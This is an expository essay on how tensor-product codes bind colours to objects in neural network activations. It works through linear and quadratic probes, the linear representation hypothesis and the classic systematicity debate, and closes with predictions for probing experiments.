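The condition fails even if each scene contains a single object. The difference between a lone red cube and a lone blue cube isn't parallel to the difference between a lone red sphere and a lone blue sphere. One could object that "colour" isn't a concept in Park and colleagues' sense, because they define a concept as something one can change in isolation, and in a scene with two objects nobody can change "the colour" without choosing an object. But that doesn't explain the failure with a single object, where it is clear what "the colour" refers to. Park and colleagues' own example also has the same form as the comparison of cubes and spheres. King and queen are different people from man and woman,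 yet the condition requires that changing the sex produce parallel displacements in both pairs.

The choice of examples can hide the failure. If both objects are present in every scene and always change colour together, the difference is always (*r*_cube + *r*_sphere) ⊗ (red − blue), and "colour" seems to have a single direction. Testing only one role has a similar effect. In Zhang and McCoy's networks for lists of numbers, vector analogies found the right list 99.2% of the time. For example, replacing 1 with 5 in the second position of one list produced nearly the same displacement as the same replacement in another list. Both halves of each analogy made the same replacements in the same positions, so the result supports a direction for "the second number is 5" but does not show whether "5" has one.

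A search for features in such a code would probably find echo features of red but no general one. Wattenberg and Viégas note that this resembles a 2023 result from Trenton Bricken and colleagues, who studied a small language model. They found one feature for prepositions in scientific and statistical text and another for prepositions in discussions of poetry, but no single feature for English prepositions. The resemblance is only suggestive, because features can split by context for reasons unrelated to binding.

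### "Something is red"

Although "red" has no single displacement, it has a single readout. Multiplying *B* by red\* from the right removes the other colours and leaves the sum of the role vectors of the red objects. In the first scene this sum is (1, 0), the cube's role vector, and in the second it is (0.6, 0.8), the sphere's. If both objects are red, the sum is (1.6, 0.8), and if neither is red, it is (0, 0).

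To turn this into a count, add up the unbinding vectors:

*s* = *u*_cube + *u*_sphere = (1, 0.5)

By the definition of unbinding vectors, the dot product of *s* with every role is 1. Its dot products with the four sums above therefore count the red things, giving 1, 1, 2 and 0. The whole operation is linear in *B*, with weights *s* ⊗ red\*, so the number of red things has a linear readout. Thresholding this readout at 0.5 gives a probe for "something is red".

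Smolensky had already noted this counting in a footnote. If each role unit and filler unit is 1 when a simple property is present and 0 when it is absent, then a unit in the product has the value *n* when *n* different things have both properties. With logical addition, where 1 + 1 = 1, the unit would be 1 if anything had both properties and 0 otherwise. Smolensky used ordinary addition because the mathematics is simpler. He also pointed out that a single operation can determine whether a given symbol appears anywhere in a tree encoded as a tensor product.

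The test about change and the test about reading give different results. Painting the cube red and painting the sphere red each raise the count of red objects by 1, but they move the activation vector in different directions. A linear probe for "something is red" can therefore be perfectly accurate in a network that has no common displacement for red.

Counting also requires less of the role vectors than unbinding does. It needs only a vector *s* whose dot product with every role is 1. Take three roles in two dimensions, (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1). They can't be linearly independent, so exact unbinding is impossible, but *s* = (1, 0) counts correctly. "Something is red" requires even less, because the dot products only need to be positive. If we bring back the cone, with role vector (0, 1), and use *s* = (1, 0.5), a red cone adds only 0.5 to the count, but a threshold of 0.25 still detects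 every scene with something red in it.

The count is noisier than the reading for one role. If there are *n* roles at right angles, each of length 1, the vector *s* has length √*n*, so independent noise in the entries of *B* makes the count √*n* times as noisy. For 64 roles that is a factor of 8, while the difference between no red things and one red thing is still 1.

"Exactly one thing is red" has no linear readout. Consider the four ways of painting the two objects:

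- both red: *r*_cube ⊗ red + *r*_sphere ⊗ red
- neither red: *r*_cube ⊗ blue + *r*_sphere ⊗ blue
- only the cube red: *r*_cube ⊗ red + *r*_sphere ⊗ blue
- only the sphere red: *r*_cube ⊗ blue + *r*_sphere ⊗ red

The first two codes add up to the same matrix as the last two, since each sum contains every pair once. If a linear probe gave a positive score to each of the last two scenes and a negative score to each of the first two, its total would be positive for the last two and negative for the first two. But a linear probe's total depends only on the sum of the codes and the number of scenes, so the totals must be equal and no such probe exists.

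Smolensky gives the same arithmetic for the strings *ax*, *bx*, *ay* and *by*. He notes that they share so many bindings that their codes are linearly dependent "no matter how the bindings are represented". Any code that adds up one vector per pair therefore has this limitation, whether it uses tensor products or a separate neuron for every pair. A network can get around it with one non-linear step, such as checking that the count is between 0.5 and 1.5.

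### "Alice is red"

Fixed roles are natural for a board with 64 squares, but less so for language, where a text can introduce any name at any time. A network could instead have a few general-purpose slots, such as "the first person mentioned" and "the second person mentioned", and put both the name and the colour into the same slot. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes such a mechanism as a common finding about language models. Given a text about fruit in boxes A, B and C, the model uses the fact that box B came second to retrieve the second fruit. Binding IDs are also slot labels of a kind. Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt found that language models use these vectors to mark an entity and its attribute as belonging together.

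If a single vector holds all the slots, the code is

*h* = Σₖ *r*ₖ ⊗ (*e*ₖ + *a*ₖ)

where *r*ₖ is the vector for slot *k*, *e*ₖ is the name in it and *a*ₖ is the colour. "Slot 1 is red" is a statement about a fixed role, so it has a direction and a readout just as "the cube is red" does. But "Alice is red" is a different statement, because Alice can be in either slot.

No linear probe can read it. If Alice is red and Bob is blue, there are two possible codes, depending on who comes first:

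- *r*₁ ⊗ (Alice + red) + *r*₂ ⊗ (Bob + blue)
- *r*₁ ⊗ (Bob + blue) + *r*₂ ⊗ (Alice + red)

Their sum is (*r*₁ + *r*₂) ⊗ (Alice + Bob + red + blue). If instead Alice is blue and Bob is red, the two codes are

- *r*₁ ⊗ (Alice + blue) + *r*₂ ⊗ (Bob + red)
- *r*₁ ⊗ (Bob + red) + *r*₂ ⊗ (Alice + blue)

and their sum is the same. A probe for "Alice is red" would have to give positive scores to the first two codes and negative scores to the other two, while the totals for the two groups have to be equal. That is impossible, whatever the slot vectors are and however many dimensions the network has.

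The proof depends on Alice's slot being different in different texts. If Alice always comes first, "Alice is red" is true exactly when "slot 1 is red" is true, and a linear probe will work perfectly until the order changes.

This result also depends on the network adding the name and the colour within each slot. Replacing the tensor products with a separate matrix for each slot doesn't change the result, because the same terms still appear in both sums. But if the network multiplied Alice's vector by red's and Bob's by blue's, then added the two products, Alice would be a fixed role like the cube, and the statement would again have a linear readout.

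The information is still in *h*, and a quadratic readout can recover it. Let alice\* be a vector that has dot product 1 with Alice and 0 with every other name and colour, and let red\* do the same for red. For each slot, *u*ₖᵀ*h* alice\* is 1 if Alice is in it and 0 otherwise, and *u*ₖᵀ*h* red\* is 1 if red is. Multiply the two numbers and add up over the slots:

*q*(*h*) = Σₖ (*u*ₖᵀ*h* alice\*)(*u*ₖᵀ*h* red\*)

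| Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Product for slot 1 | Product for slot 2 | *q*(*h*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, red | Bob, blue | 1 × 1 | 0 × 0 | 1 |
| Bob, blue | Alice, red | 0 × 0 | 1 × 1 | 1 |
| Alice, blue | Bob, red | 1 × 0 | 0 × 1 | 0 |
| Bob, red | Alice, blue | 0 × 1 | 1 × 0 | 0 |

If the slot vectors have length 1 and are at right angles, *h* alice\* is the label of Alice's slot, *h* red\* is the label of the slot with red in it, and *q* is their dot product. The readout compares the two labels, regardless of which slot they belong to. Wattenberg and Viégas informally made a related point about binding IDs. All that matters is whether two IDs match, so the IDs could be practically random from one text to the next, and an ordinary linear probe may find nothing useful.

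The proof applies to one activation vector at one layer. A network can do the multiplication and write the result into a later layer as a new feature, "Alice is red", which a linear probe could then read.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, found a large gap between linear and quadratic readouts in DINOv2-Large, a network trained on images. Each test image contained 18 objects at random places, drawn from 64 combinations of eight colours and eight shapes. For each combination, they trained probes on the network's summary vector for the whole image to predict whether that combination was present. They estimated how much of the information about combinations each kind of probe recovered, beyond what follows from knowing which colours and shapes appear. Linear probes recovered 0.8% and quadratic probes 37.9%. A much larger neural network used as a probe recovered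 only a little more, 42.4%.

The 0.8% figure slightly understates how well the linear probes do. To treat all the probes alike, Huang and colleagues subtracted the information about separate colours and shapes that a quadratic probe can extract. Based on their reported losses, subtracting only what a linear probe can extract would raise the figure to about 9%, still far below 38%.

Huang and colleagues also tried a restricted quadratic probe, which projects the summary vector once with a matrix for the colour and once with a matrix for the shape, then takes the dot product. The readout *q* has the same form, with a name in place of the shape. The restricted probe had a sixth as many weights as the full quadratic probe but removed 57.7% of the errors that constant guessing makes, compared with 63.0% for the full probe and 37.4% for the linear one. If the network had multiplied colours by shapes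 and kept all the products independent, a linear probe would have been enough. The results fit a code that links colour and shape through something that varies from image to image, such as location. But other codes could also produce these results, and Huang and colleagues note that the network may not use what their probes extract.

*Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025) reports a similar gap in detecting whether two patches of an image belong to the same object. From the middle layers of DINOv2-Large onwards, a quadratic comparison of the two patches' vectors was clearly more accurate than a linear one. This is weaker evidence about the code than it seems, because no linear function of two vectors can tell in general whether they match. Its scores for the pairs (A, A) and (B, B) have the same sum as its scores for (A, B) and (B, A), so it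 can't score both matching pairs higher than both mismatched ones. Comparing the vectors directly also worked better than first assigning each patch to an object and then comparing the assignments, which is more informative.

### The shared part of red

"The cube is red" and "the sphere is red" have different directions, but the directions can have something in common. Let *r̄* be the average of the role vectors, and write each role as *r*ᵢ = *r̄* + *d*ᵢ, where *d*ᵢ is what distinguishes role *i* from the average. Because the tensor product is linear in the role,

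*r*ᵢ ⊗ red = *r̄* ⊗ red + *d*ᵢ ⊗ red

The first term is a shared direction for red, and it is the same for every role. The second term is specific to the role. In the example *r̄* = (0.8, 0.4), and the remainders are (0.2, −0.4) for the cube and (−0.2, 0.4) for the sphere. The first scene splits into

```
shared part         role-specific part       first scene
[ 0.8  0.8 ]   +    [  0.2  -0.2 ]     =     [ 1  0.6 ]
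[ 0.4  0.4 ]        [ -0.4   0.4 ]           [ 0  0.8 ]
```

The second scene has the same shared part, but its role-specific part has the opposite sign. The shared part is therefore the plain sum of colours that gave rise to the binding problem, and the role-specific part contains all the information about which object has which colour. The counting vector *s* = (1, 0.5) has dot product 1 with *r̄* and 0 with both remainders, so it can count red things without distinguishing between them.

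How large the shared part is depends on how much the roles overlap. For *n* role vectors of length 1 whose dot products average ρ, the squared length of *r̄* is

(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*

With two roles and ρ = 0.6, the shared direction accounts for 80% of the squared length of the red-cube vector. With 64 roles at right angles, it accounts for 1/64, or less than 2%. If the roles are linearly independent, their average is never zero, so the shared part can't vanish, but it can be too small to be of much use.

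These percentages, like the cosines, depend on the coordinates. After the change of coordinates that put the cube and the sphere at right angles, the shared part accounts for 50% instead of 80%. Any linear map takes the old shared part and remainders to the new ones, because the average of the transformed roles is the transform of the average. But the split depends on which roles are included, so adding a cone would change *r̄* and all the remainders.

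A shared direction in this sense is weaker than the direction for red that Park and colleagues require. Their condition is that every displacement be parallel to that direction, while here each displacement also has a component that differs from role to role. In a tensor-product code, each role has a direction for red, but it doesn't follow that one direction for red serves all roles.

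## Does per-role linearity rescue the hypothesis or concede the point?

People who accept all of this algebra can still disagree about the linear representation hypothesis. Some would say it survives because a tensor-product code is a sum of directions, one for each role-filler pair. Others would say it fails because it requires "red" to have a single direction, and in this code the direction for "red" changes with its role.

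### The case for a rescue

The case for rescuing the hypothesis starts from the fact that "feature" has no agreed definition. Elhage and colleagues meant roughly any interpretable property of the input, and "the cube is red" fits that description as well as "red" does. In Zhang and McCoy's formulation of the hypothesis, each concept in a set has its own vector, and an activation vector is the sum of those vectors. If the concepts are role-filler pairs, a tensor-product code satisfies this definition exactly.

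One reply is that a free choice of features could save almost any hypothesis of this kind. If pairs of concepts count as features, it is hard to exclude triples or whole scenes. Zhang and McCoy also object that a list of separate pairs leaves out how the concepts are related. On such a list, "the cube is red" is no more closely related to "the sphere is red" than to "the sphere is blue".

The rescue also needs pairs to behave linearly, and by Olah's two criteria they do. The code for a scene is the sum of its pairs, and a half-strength red cube is half the vector of a full-strength one. But a pair has only one intensity, even though it has two parts. Suppose the length of the role vector stands for how likely it is that there is a cube, and the length of the colour vector for how strong the colour is. Since

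(½*r*_cube) ⊗ red = *r*_cube ⊗ (½red)

a doubtful cube that is bright red has the same code as a certain cube that is pale red. A plain sum would keep these apart, because ½cube + red differs from cube + ½red. So pairs do scale, but a network that needs both intensities has to store one of them somewhere else.

The last premise is that a linear function can read the pairs. This is true in the full product when the role vectors are linearly independent and the filler vectors are too, but not every definition requires it. Olah, writing for Anthropic, considered a third criterion, that a linear function can recover a feature's intensity up to some noise, but left it out for now. Pairs can also add up without being easy to read. In one of Zhang and McCoy's networks, a trained linear probe identified the number at one position only 59% of the time, although a tensor-product approximation of the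 same activations let the network produce the whole list almost without error.

Zhang and McCoy use this result to argue that tensor products cover cases that one-dimensional linearity misses. But the probe failed because it was linear, not because it had too few dimensions, since it had a separate output for each of 20 numbers. A defender of the rescue therefore has to decide whether the hypothesis requires information to be linearly readable.

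Zhang and McCoy conclude that tensor products "encapsulate" the linear representation hypothesis and add structure to it, which makes tensor products more expressive. That is right if the features are single numbers, since a sum of numbers can't record their order. If the features are pairs, the hypothesis is more expressive, because it lets each pair have any vector, while a tensor-product code builds the vectors by a rule. Tensor-product codes are then a special case of sums of pair directions. Finding a tensor product in a network would therefore imply that the hypothesis with pairs as its features is true, so it would be odd to treat the finding as evidence against that version.

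Lee and colleagues, who trained the factored probe on the Othello model, suggest that linear directions may be projections of a more structured underlying representation. One of their examples is a small transformer trained on multiplication, in which a linear direction can pick out each digit. The ten digits sit at the corners of a pentagonal prism, with odd and even digits at opposite ends and each digit's remainder after division by 5 determining its position around the pentagon. A list of ten directions would miss this arrangement. But the arrangement is additive rather than multiplicative, because each corner is the sum of a vector for the end and a vector for the position on the pentagon. So even when linear directions reflect a richer structure, that structure need not be a tensor product.

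### The case for a concession

The opposing argument starts from why the hypothesis was interesting, which is that the same direction turned up again in new contexts. Park and colleagues' definition requires a direction to work across contexts. A direction for French that worked only in texts about cooking would be much less interesting.

A defender can reply that one line of work, not the hypothesis itself, requires reusing the same direction for every object. The reply is correct about the definitions, since neither the 2022 definition by Elhage and colleagues nor Olah's later criteria require such reuse. But it is weak about the practice, because researchers rely on reuse when they find a steering vector on one set of prompts and apply it to others, whichever definition they cite.

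Red has no single direction unless the role vectors are parallel, and the defender can only reply that the failure is a matter of degree. Calling the shared part of red "the direction for red" would be roughly accurate if the roles overlap as much as the cube and the sphere do, but very inaccurate if there are many roles at right angles to each other.

Finally, the vector for "red cube" isn't the sum of a vector for "red" and a vector for "cube". If every pair vector were a sum of this kind, the two scenes would again have the same code. The difference between their codes, (*r*_cube − *r*_sphere) ⊗ (red − blue), therefore also prevents the pair vectors from all being sums. Any code in which the difference between the scenes is zero loses the binding, whether or not it uses tensor products.

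The defender's best answer is that the hypothesis was never meant to cover this case. "Concepts combine by addition" would then mean that a scene's vector is the sum of the vectors for its facts, such as "the cube is red" and "the sphere is blue", not that each fact's vector is the sum of the vectors for its parts. This position is consistent, but it gives up part of the hypothesis's original appeal, which was that you could build the vector for a new combination by adding familiar ones.

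Per-role linearity preserves the claim that the activation is a weighted sum of directions, with pairs as the features. It gives up the claim that "red" is itself one of those directions, and the operation that joins red to the cube still isn't addition. The linear representation hypothesis therefore survives intact if the name refers only to the first claim.

### Red as a subspace

There are readings between these two that keep "red" as a single thing without making it a single direction. One is that red is a subspace, namely the set of all matrices *r* ⊗ red, for every possible role vector *r*. In the example, red and blue are each a plane in the four-dimensional space of matrices. So is the cube, if we take all the matrices *r*_cube ⊗ *f*:

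```
red            blue           cube
[ a  0 ]       [ 0  a ]       [ a  b ]
[ b  0 ]       [ 0  b ]       [ 0  0 ]
```

Olah's revised definition allows features like this. Just as each weekday can have its own ray within one plane, each object can have its own ray within the red plane. The cube's ray runs through (1, 0) in the left column and the sphere's through (0.6, 0.8). The ray identifies which object is red, and the distance along it measures how red the object is.

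Both criteria hold between the red cube and the blue sphere. The code for the first scene is the sum of a red part, its left column, and a blue part, its right column. Either part can grow without affecting the other. Olah notes that addition works if features are at right angles. The red and blue planes are at right angles because the colour vectors are, even though the cube and sphere vectors overlap.

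If two objects are both red, the left column of their sum is (1.6, 0.8), which lies on neither object's ray. If some third object had a role vector in that direction, about (0.89, 0.45), the code would be the same as for that object alone in a stronger red. The weekday circle has a similar problem, since equal amounts of Tuesday and Thursday would add up to a vector in Wednesday's direction. If the role vectors are independent, no such third object exists, and unbinding recovers both red objects.

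Between red and the cube, the criteria fail. The two planes share a line, and the red cube lies on it:

```
[ 1  0 ]
[ 0  0 ]
```

The vector for a red cube, *r*_cube ⊗ red, lies in both the red plane and the cube plane, so it isn't the sum of a red part and a separate cube part. Because the planes share this direction, together they span only three dimensions instead of four. Adding a vector from each plane can give *r*_sphere ⊗ red + *r*_cube ⊗ blue, which represents a red sphere and a blue cube. Addition can therefore combine two coloured objects in a scene, but it doesn't bind a colour to an object.

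The subspace reading is also weaker than the tensor-product account. It assigns each colour a plane but allows the objects to be arranged differently in each one. In a tensor-product code, the cube's ray and the sphere's ray meet at the same angle in the red plane as in the blue plane, because of the product rule for cosines.

The red plane might also be just a bundle of directions that someone has chosen to group, rather than one feature. Olah suggests testing for this by looking for continuity. If a network represents midnight on Tuesday as a point between Tuesday and Wednesday, that is evidence for a single feature with several dimensions. Roles such as places in an image might pass this test, because there are other places between any two places. It is hard to say what would lie between a cube and a sphere, so for shapes a bundle seems the more accurate description.

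### Red as an operator

The other middle reading is that red is a linear operator, a rule that turns one vector into another and respects sums and multiples. Given a role vector, it returns the direction for "this object is red":

```
( a, b )   ->   [ a  0 ]
                [ b  0 ]
```

The rule maps the cube's vector to the red-cube direction and the sphere's vector to the red-sphere direction. It also works for an object that has never appeared in red, provided the object has a role vector. So red does have one reusable representation in this code, which is a rule for making directions from role vectors.

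These operators can be added and scaled. Half-strength red is half the red operator, and the red operator minus the blue one maps any object to the displacement from its blue version to its red one. All the algebra that people wanted from a red direction still works, but on operators instead. The tensor product also doesn't fix which role is the operator and which is the input, so one can equally treat the cube as the operator, which gives back the matrix *M*_cube that turned a colour into a coloured cube.

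This idea has a precedent in distributional semantics, which derives vectors for words from their contexts in large collections of text. In 2010 Marco Baroni and Roberto Zamparelli proposed representing nouns as vectors and adjectives as matrices. They fitted a matrix for each adjective so that multiplying it by a noun's vector approximated the vector derived from the whole phrase's contexts. These matrices predicted the vectors of phrases left out of the fitting better than rival methods, which included adding the adjective's vector to the noun's.

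The adjective matrices return a vector in the same space as the nouns, so we can apply a second adjective to go from "red cube" to "big red cube". The full tensor product returns a larger object each time. Otherwise the two methods are similar. If we give the adjectives linearly independent vectors, any set of adjective matrices is a linear map applied to a tensor product, by the same argument that applied to a matrix for each role. The adjective matrices can be tested because there are far more nouns than dimensions in a noun vector, so a matrix that fits some of the nouns makes definite predictions about the others.

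Whether an operator satisfies the linear representation hypothesis depends on what we want from the hypothesis. An operator is linear, but we must choose an object to apply it to before we can add it to an activation vector or take its dot product with one. The most neutral choice is the average role vector. This gives *r̄* ⊗ red, the shared part of red, which still has the same weaknesses.

### Are the parts present in the product?

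Philosophers had an earlier version of this argument, about human thought. In 1988 Fodor and Pylyshyn pointed out that people who can think that Mary loves John can also think that John loves Mary. They called this systematicity, and explained it by supposing that thoughts, like sentences, are made of parts that can be rearranged. They thought a neural network with such parts would merely implement a classical symbol system, and one without them couldn't explain systematicity. Smolensky offered the tensor product as a third option, a way to build structured representations without stringing symbols together.

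Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 with a test for what counts as a part. Aydede, in *Language of Thought* (1997), quotes it: one expression is a classical constituent of another only if "the first is tokened whenever the second is tokened". To token an expression is to produce an actual instance of it. Anyone who writes "Jack loves Jill" has also written "Jack". But a network that holds the matrix

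```
[ 1  0.6 ]
[ 0  0.8 ]
```

need not hold the vector for red or the vector for the cube anywhere as a separate pattern of activity. Fodor and McLaughlin concluded that the matrix may represent a structure but doesn't have one. They added that parts which aren't there can't cause anything, so nothing the network does can depend on them.

They also objected that a vector can be broken up in more than one way. The matrix above represents a red cube and a blue sphere, but it also represents a cube coloured red plus 0.6 of blue and a cone, with role vector (0, 1), coloured 0.8 of blue. *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture* (Guarini, 1996) replies that a network can be wired to break the vector up in the intended way. A classical system also needs some way to divide "Jack loves Jill" at the spaces, and not into "Ja", "cklov" and "esJill". This reply seems right as long as the roles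 are fixed and linearly independent. If the cube, the sphere and the cone can all appear, with colours of any strength, no wiring can pick out the intended description, because both descriptions have the same vector.

The 1990 test is too strict to be of much use here, because it would count against a plain sum too. A network that holds cube + red as one vector doesn't hold a separate pattern for red, and countless other pairs of vectors have the same sum. Someone who accepts that a feature is present in a sum of directions can't use this test to deny that a pair is present in a tensor-product code.

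A pair still differs from its factors. Subtracting *r*_cube ⊗ red from the first scene leaves exactly the code for a lone blue sphere, but no fixed vector for "red" can be subtracted to remove the colour from whichever object has it. In this sense the code contains the pair but not red on its own, which is roughly the conclusion already drawn from the rescue and the concession.

The claim about causes has fared worse. Aydede observed that it was an empirical claim that its supporters had treated as obvious instead of arguing for. Zhang and McCoy have since built activation vectors out of roles and fillers and fed them into the second half of trained networks, which produced the right list more than 99.9% of the time. Those networks evidently respond to the structure that the product describes, whether or not they contain a separate copy of its factors.

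Fodor and McLaughlin also objected that a neural network that represents *aRb* isn't guaranteed to be able to represent *bRa*, whereas a classical system needs no special arrangement to do both. As Guarini quotes them, one could wire a network so that it represents *aRb* if and only if it represents *zSq*, or even *The Last of the Mohicans*. Guarini accepts this about neural networks in general but not about tensor products. Given vectors for *a*, *R* and *b* and for the three grammatical roles, multiplying and adding will produce *bRa* as reliably as *aRb*.

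The argument continued. Smolensky later said that vectors encode classical trees, whose structure explains the facts "acausally", and Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the problem of systematicity (continued)*, called this a free lunch. Tetzlaff (2006), in *BEE-ING THERE*, still held that neural networks fail to explain systematicity because their representations don't literally contain their parts. Aydede thought both camps had misjudged what was at stake. In Aydede's view, a system has a language of thought if it has combinatorial structure and its processing responds to that structure, and how it stores the parts is a matter of implementation.

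### How little does pair-level linearity rule out?

The complaint about guarantees applies fully to pair vectors that follow no rule. Lormand's *Connectionist Languages of Thought* (1991) discusses networks that have one node for each whole thought. Nothing in such a network ensures that a node for "Mary loves John" comes with a node for "John loves Mary", so a theorist has to stipulate each connection. A network with an unrelated direction for every pair has the same problem.

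This raises a more general worry that the hypothesis becomes trivial. If we call each state in a finite list a feature, then a network's activation vector in each state is 1 times the vector of that state's feature, which is a weighted sum with a single term. The hypothesis is then true of any network, even one with random weights. If the vectors are also linearly independent, there is a linear readout for any property of the states, including "exactly one thing is red".

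Pairs are not as bad as this, provided that a scene has more than one role. With two objects and two colours, the hypothesis with pairs as its features requires

code(both red) + code(both blue) = code(only the cube red) + code(only the sphere red)

Four arbitrary vectors would almost never satisfy this equation. It rules out any interaction in which the colour of the sphere changes how the network stores the colour of the cube. The restriction is severe for longer structures. Zhang and McCoy use lists of six numbers from a vocabulary of 20, so 120 pair vectors have to account for 64 million possible lists.

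| Features | Vectors for six-number lists | What the claim rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Whole lists | 64,000,000 | Nothing |
| Number-position pairs | 120 | Interactions between positions |
| Numbers alone | 20 | Any record of order |

But if its features are pairs, the hypothesis doesn't constrain how the pair vectors relate to one another. And if the activations come only from scenes with a single object, each pair is a whole state, so the claim is empty after all.

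A tensor product doesn't fix this on its own, even though it uses the same vector for red with every object. If the role vectors are linearly independent and the filler vectors are too, a linear map can send each product to any vector, so any table of pair vectors can be written as a tensor product followed by a linear map. The 64-dimensional version of the Othello probe had this much freedom.

The claim gains content when the role vectors have fewer dimensions than there are roles. The cone's role vector, for instance, was 1.25 times the sphere's minus 0.75 times the cube's, so the same two numbers must relate the three objects' pair vectors in every colour. A researcher could work out these numbers from blue objects alone and then check them on red ones. Unrelated pair vectors would pass this check only by chance.

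Shared fillers work the same way. Suppose the vector for purple lies halfway between those for red and blue. Then the vector for a purple cube must lie halfway between those for a red cube and a blue cube, and the same must hold for spheres. If all the colour vectors are linearly independent, there are no such relations to check, and sharing the vectors across objects has no consequences.

In a network whose activation vectors have *D* numbers, giving each pairing of *n* roles and *m* fillers its own free vector takes *nmD* numbers. A code with *p* role dimensions and *q* filler dimensions takes *np* + *mq* numbers for the role and filler vectors and *pqD* for the map. This saves nothing when *p* = *n* and *q* = *m*. With 52 dimensions for the 64 squares and 2 for the 3 states, Lee and colleagues needed 56,582 numbers, compared with 98,304 for separate linear probes, so the restriction is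 real but moderate.

Prediction is a better test than economy, because a theory of how pairs are built should also apply to pairs that weren't used to fit it. When Zhang and McCoy fitted tensor products to their networks, they left out one number at each position, then tested the fit on lists containing at least one of the missing pairs. Given the vectors built from the fit, the networks produced the right answer 94% of the time on average and 82% in the worst case. If the pair directions were unrelated, the fitted pairs would have given no basis for predicting the missing ones.

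This result is encouraging, with two reservations. The networks had seen all the pairs in training, so the test shows that their vectors are regular, but not that the networks could handle a new pair. The role and filler vectors also had 64 dimensions each, more than enough for all the positions and numbers to be independent. The form of the tensor product therefore didn't determine the missing vectors, and the fitting procedure must have filled them in a way that happened to suit the networks. A fit with fewer dimensions than numbers would have tested the theory more strictly.

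Phillips and Halford applied a similar standard in the older debate about systematicity. They compared two common kinds of network with human subjects on generalisations that depend only on structure. Both kinds fell short of the humans, but tensor networks overcame the limitation.

Matching a network to fixed features can also be trivial if the map between them can take any form. To show that a network implements some algorithm, researchers often use a map to match the algorithm's variables to parts of the activation vector, then check that swapping those parts changes the output in the way the algorithm implies. They usually allow only linear maps, because of the linear representation hypothesis. In 2025 Denis Sutter and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, unrestricted nonlinear maps can match any network to any algorithm. They also obtained perfect scores from language models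 with random weights, which couldn't do the task. Requiring a linear map guards against this, but only if the researcher also specifies the features in advance.

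## What should probes find under each reading?

A researcher who can train probes on a network but can't change its activations has three codes to tell apart. In a shared code, the network adds the same vector for red whichever object is red. In an unrelated-pairs code, each pair, such as "red cube" or "red sphere", has its own vector, and no rule connects these vectors. In a bilinear code, each pair vector is the product of a role vector and a filler vector.

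If the pair vectors are linearly independent, a linear probe can read "the cube is red" perfectly in either of the last two codes, so high accuracy on this statement doesn't distinguish them. A probe on the shared code also succeeds when the scene has one object, but fails when it has two. A probe for "something is red" can be perfect in all three codes. On the Othello model, Lee and colleagues got 99% with both separate linear probes and their factored probe, so choosing between those two descriptions requires other evidence.

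The table shows what probes should find in clean activations under each code. Each activation vector has *D* numbers. There are *n* roles and *m* fillers, and the bilinear code has *p* role dimensions and *q* filler dimensions.

| Test | Shared code | Unrelated pairs | Bilinear code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-or-blue probe trained on lone cubes, tested on lone spheres | 100% | 50% on average | 100% if the role vectors have a positive dot product |
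| Same probe on two objects: accuracy for the cube, then the sphere | 75%, 75% | 100%, 50% | 100%, 50% for the cube and sphere vectors used here |
| Pairs missing from the probe's training data | As good as other pairs | No better than chance on average | Predictable if the missing vector follows from others |
| Numbers needed to describe the directions | *mD* | *nmD* | *np* + *mq* + *pqD* |
| Gain from a quadratic probe for "the cube is red" | None, the information is gone | None if pairs are independent | None if roles and fillers are independent |

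The "missing" pair is missing only from the probe's training data; the network may have seen it many times. In the bilinear code, the red-cone direction follows from the red-cube and red-sphere directions only because the cone's role vector is a weighted sum of the cube's and the sphere's. If the three role vectors were linearly independent, a bilinear code could also fail this test, so only a success is informative.

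Parameter count matters only together with accuracy. For the Othello board, a shared code would need only 3 × 512 = 1,536 parameters, far fewer than the factored probe, but it couldn't represent which square holds which piece.

A quadratic probe, which can also use products of two entries of the activation vector, helps most when entities move between slots, as Alice and Bob did. A large gain over a linear probe on a statement about a particular entity suggests a slot code, or pair vectors that overlap too much for a linear probe. The gain isn't by itself evidence for multiplication, because a quadratic probe also helps with "exactly one thing is red" in all three codes.

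### A probe for red that has only seen cubes

Take the usual vectors, with a cosine of 0.6 between the cube's role and the sphere's, and train a probe on lone cubes, half of them red and half blue. The simplest probe uses the average activation for red minus the average for blue as its weights:

```
[ 1  -1 ]
[ 0   0 ]
```

A lone red cube scores 1 and a lone blue cube −1, so the threshold is 0. Logistic regression with a small penalty on large weights would find the same direction, because the training examples vary only along that direction.

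When the probe is tested on lone spheres, a red one scores 0.6 and a blue one −0.6, so it classifies them all correctly even though it wasn't trained on spheres. Without noise, a cosine of 0.01 would also give 100% accuracy, so this result doesn't establish that the network has a general direction for red, though a researcher might well conclude that it does. The distance between the scores is more informative, since it shrinks in proportion to the cosine.

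The difference affects the probe's accuracy when there is noise. If every entry of the matrix has independent Gaussian noise of the same size, a probe that is 99% accurate on cubes will be about 92% accurate on spheres at a cosine of 0.6 and about 76% accurate at a cosine of 0.3.

With both objects present and coloured independently, the same probe gives these scores:

| Cube | Sphere | Score in the bilinear code | Score in a shared code |
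|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Red | 1.6 | 2 |
| Red | Blue | 0.4 | 0 |
| Blue | Red | −0.4 | 0 |
| Blue | Blue | −1.6 | −2 |

In the bilinear code, the sign always matches the cube's colour. It matches the sphere's colour only in the first and last rows, which is chance (50%). The probe that seemed to read red in general was a probe for the cube's colour that also responded to spheres when no other object was present. With the same noise as before, it would identify the cube's colour correctly 91% of the time and the sphere's 59%.

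In a shared code, the probe can only guess when the colours differ, so its accuracy is 75% for either object. Here, the test on lone spheres separates the code with unrelated pairs from the other two, and the test on scenes with two objects separates the shared code from the bilinear one.

A probe trained on scenes with two objects would learn something else. Least squares gives the cube's unbinding vector multiplied by red minus blue:

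```
[  1     -1    ]
[ -0.75   0.75 ]
```

This probe scores 1 or −1 for the cube, whatever the sphere's colour. A lone red sphere scores 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0. A researcher using the first probe would therefore report that the direction for red transfers to spheres, while a researcher using this one on the same network would report that it doesn't transfer at all. Training didn't make the first probe ignore the sphere's direction, because its training data contained no spheres.

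Single-object tests overstate how far a direction is shared. Retraining with two objects understates it, because transfer is then zero even when the role vectors overlap heavily, unless they are parallel. It seems best to train the probe on lone objects, measure the gap between its scores on other lone objects, and then add a second object whose colour varies independently.

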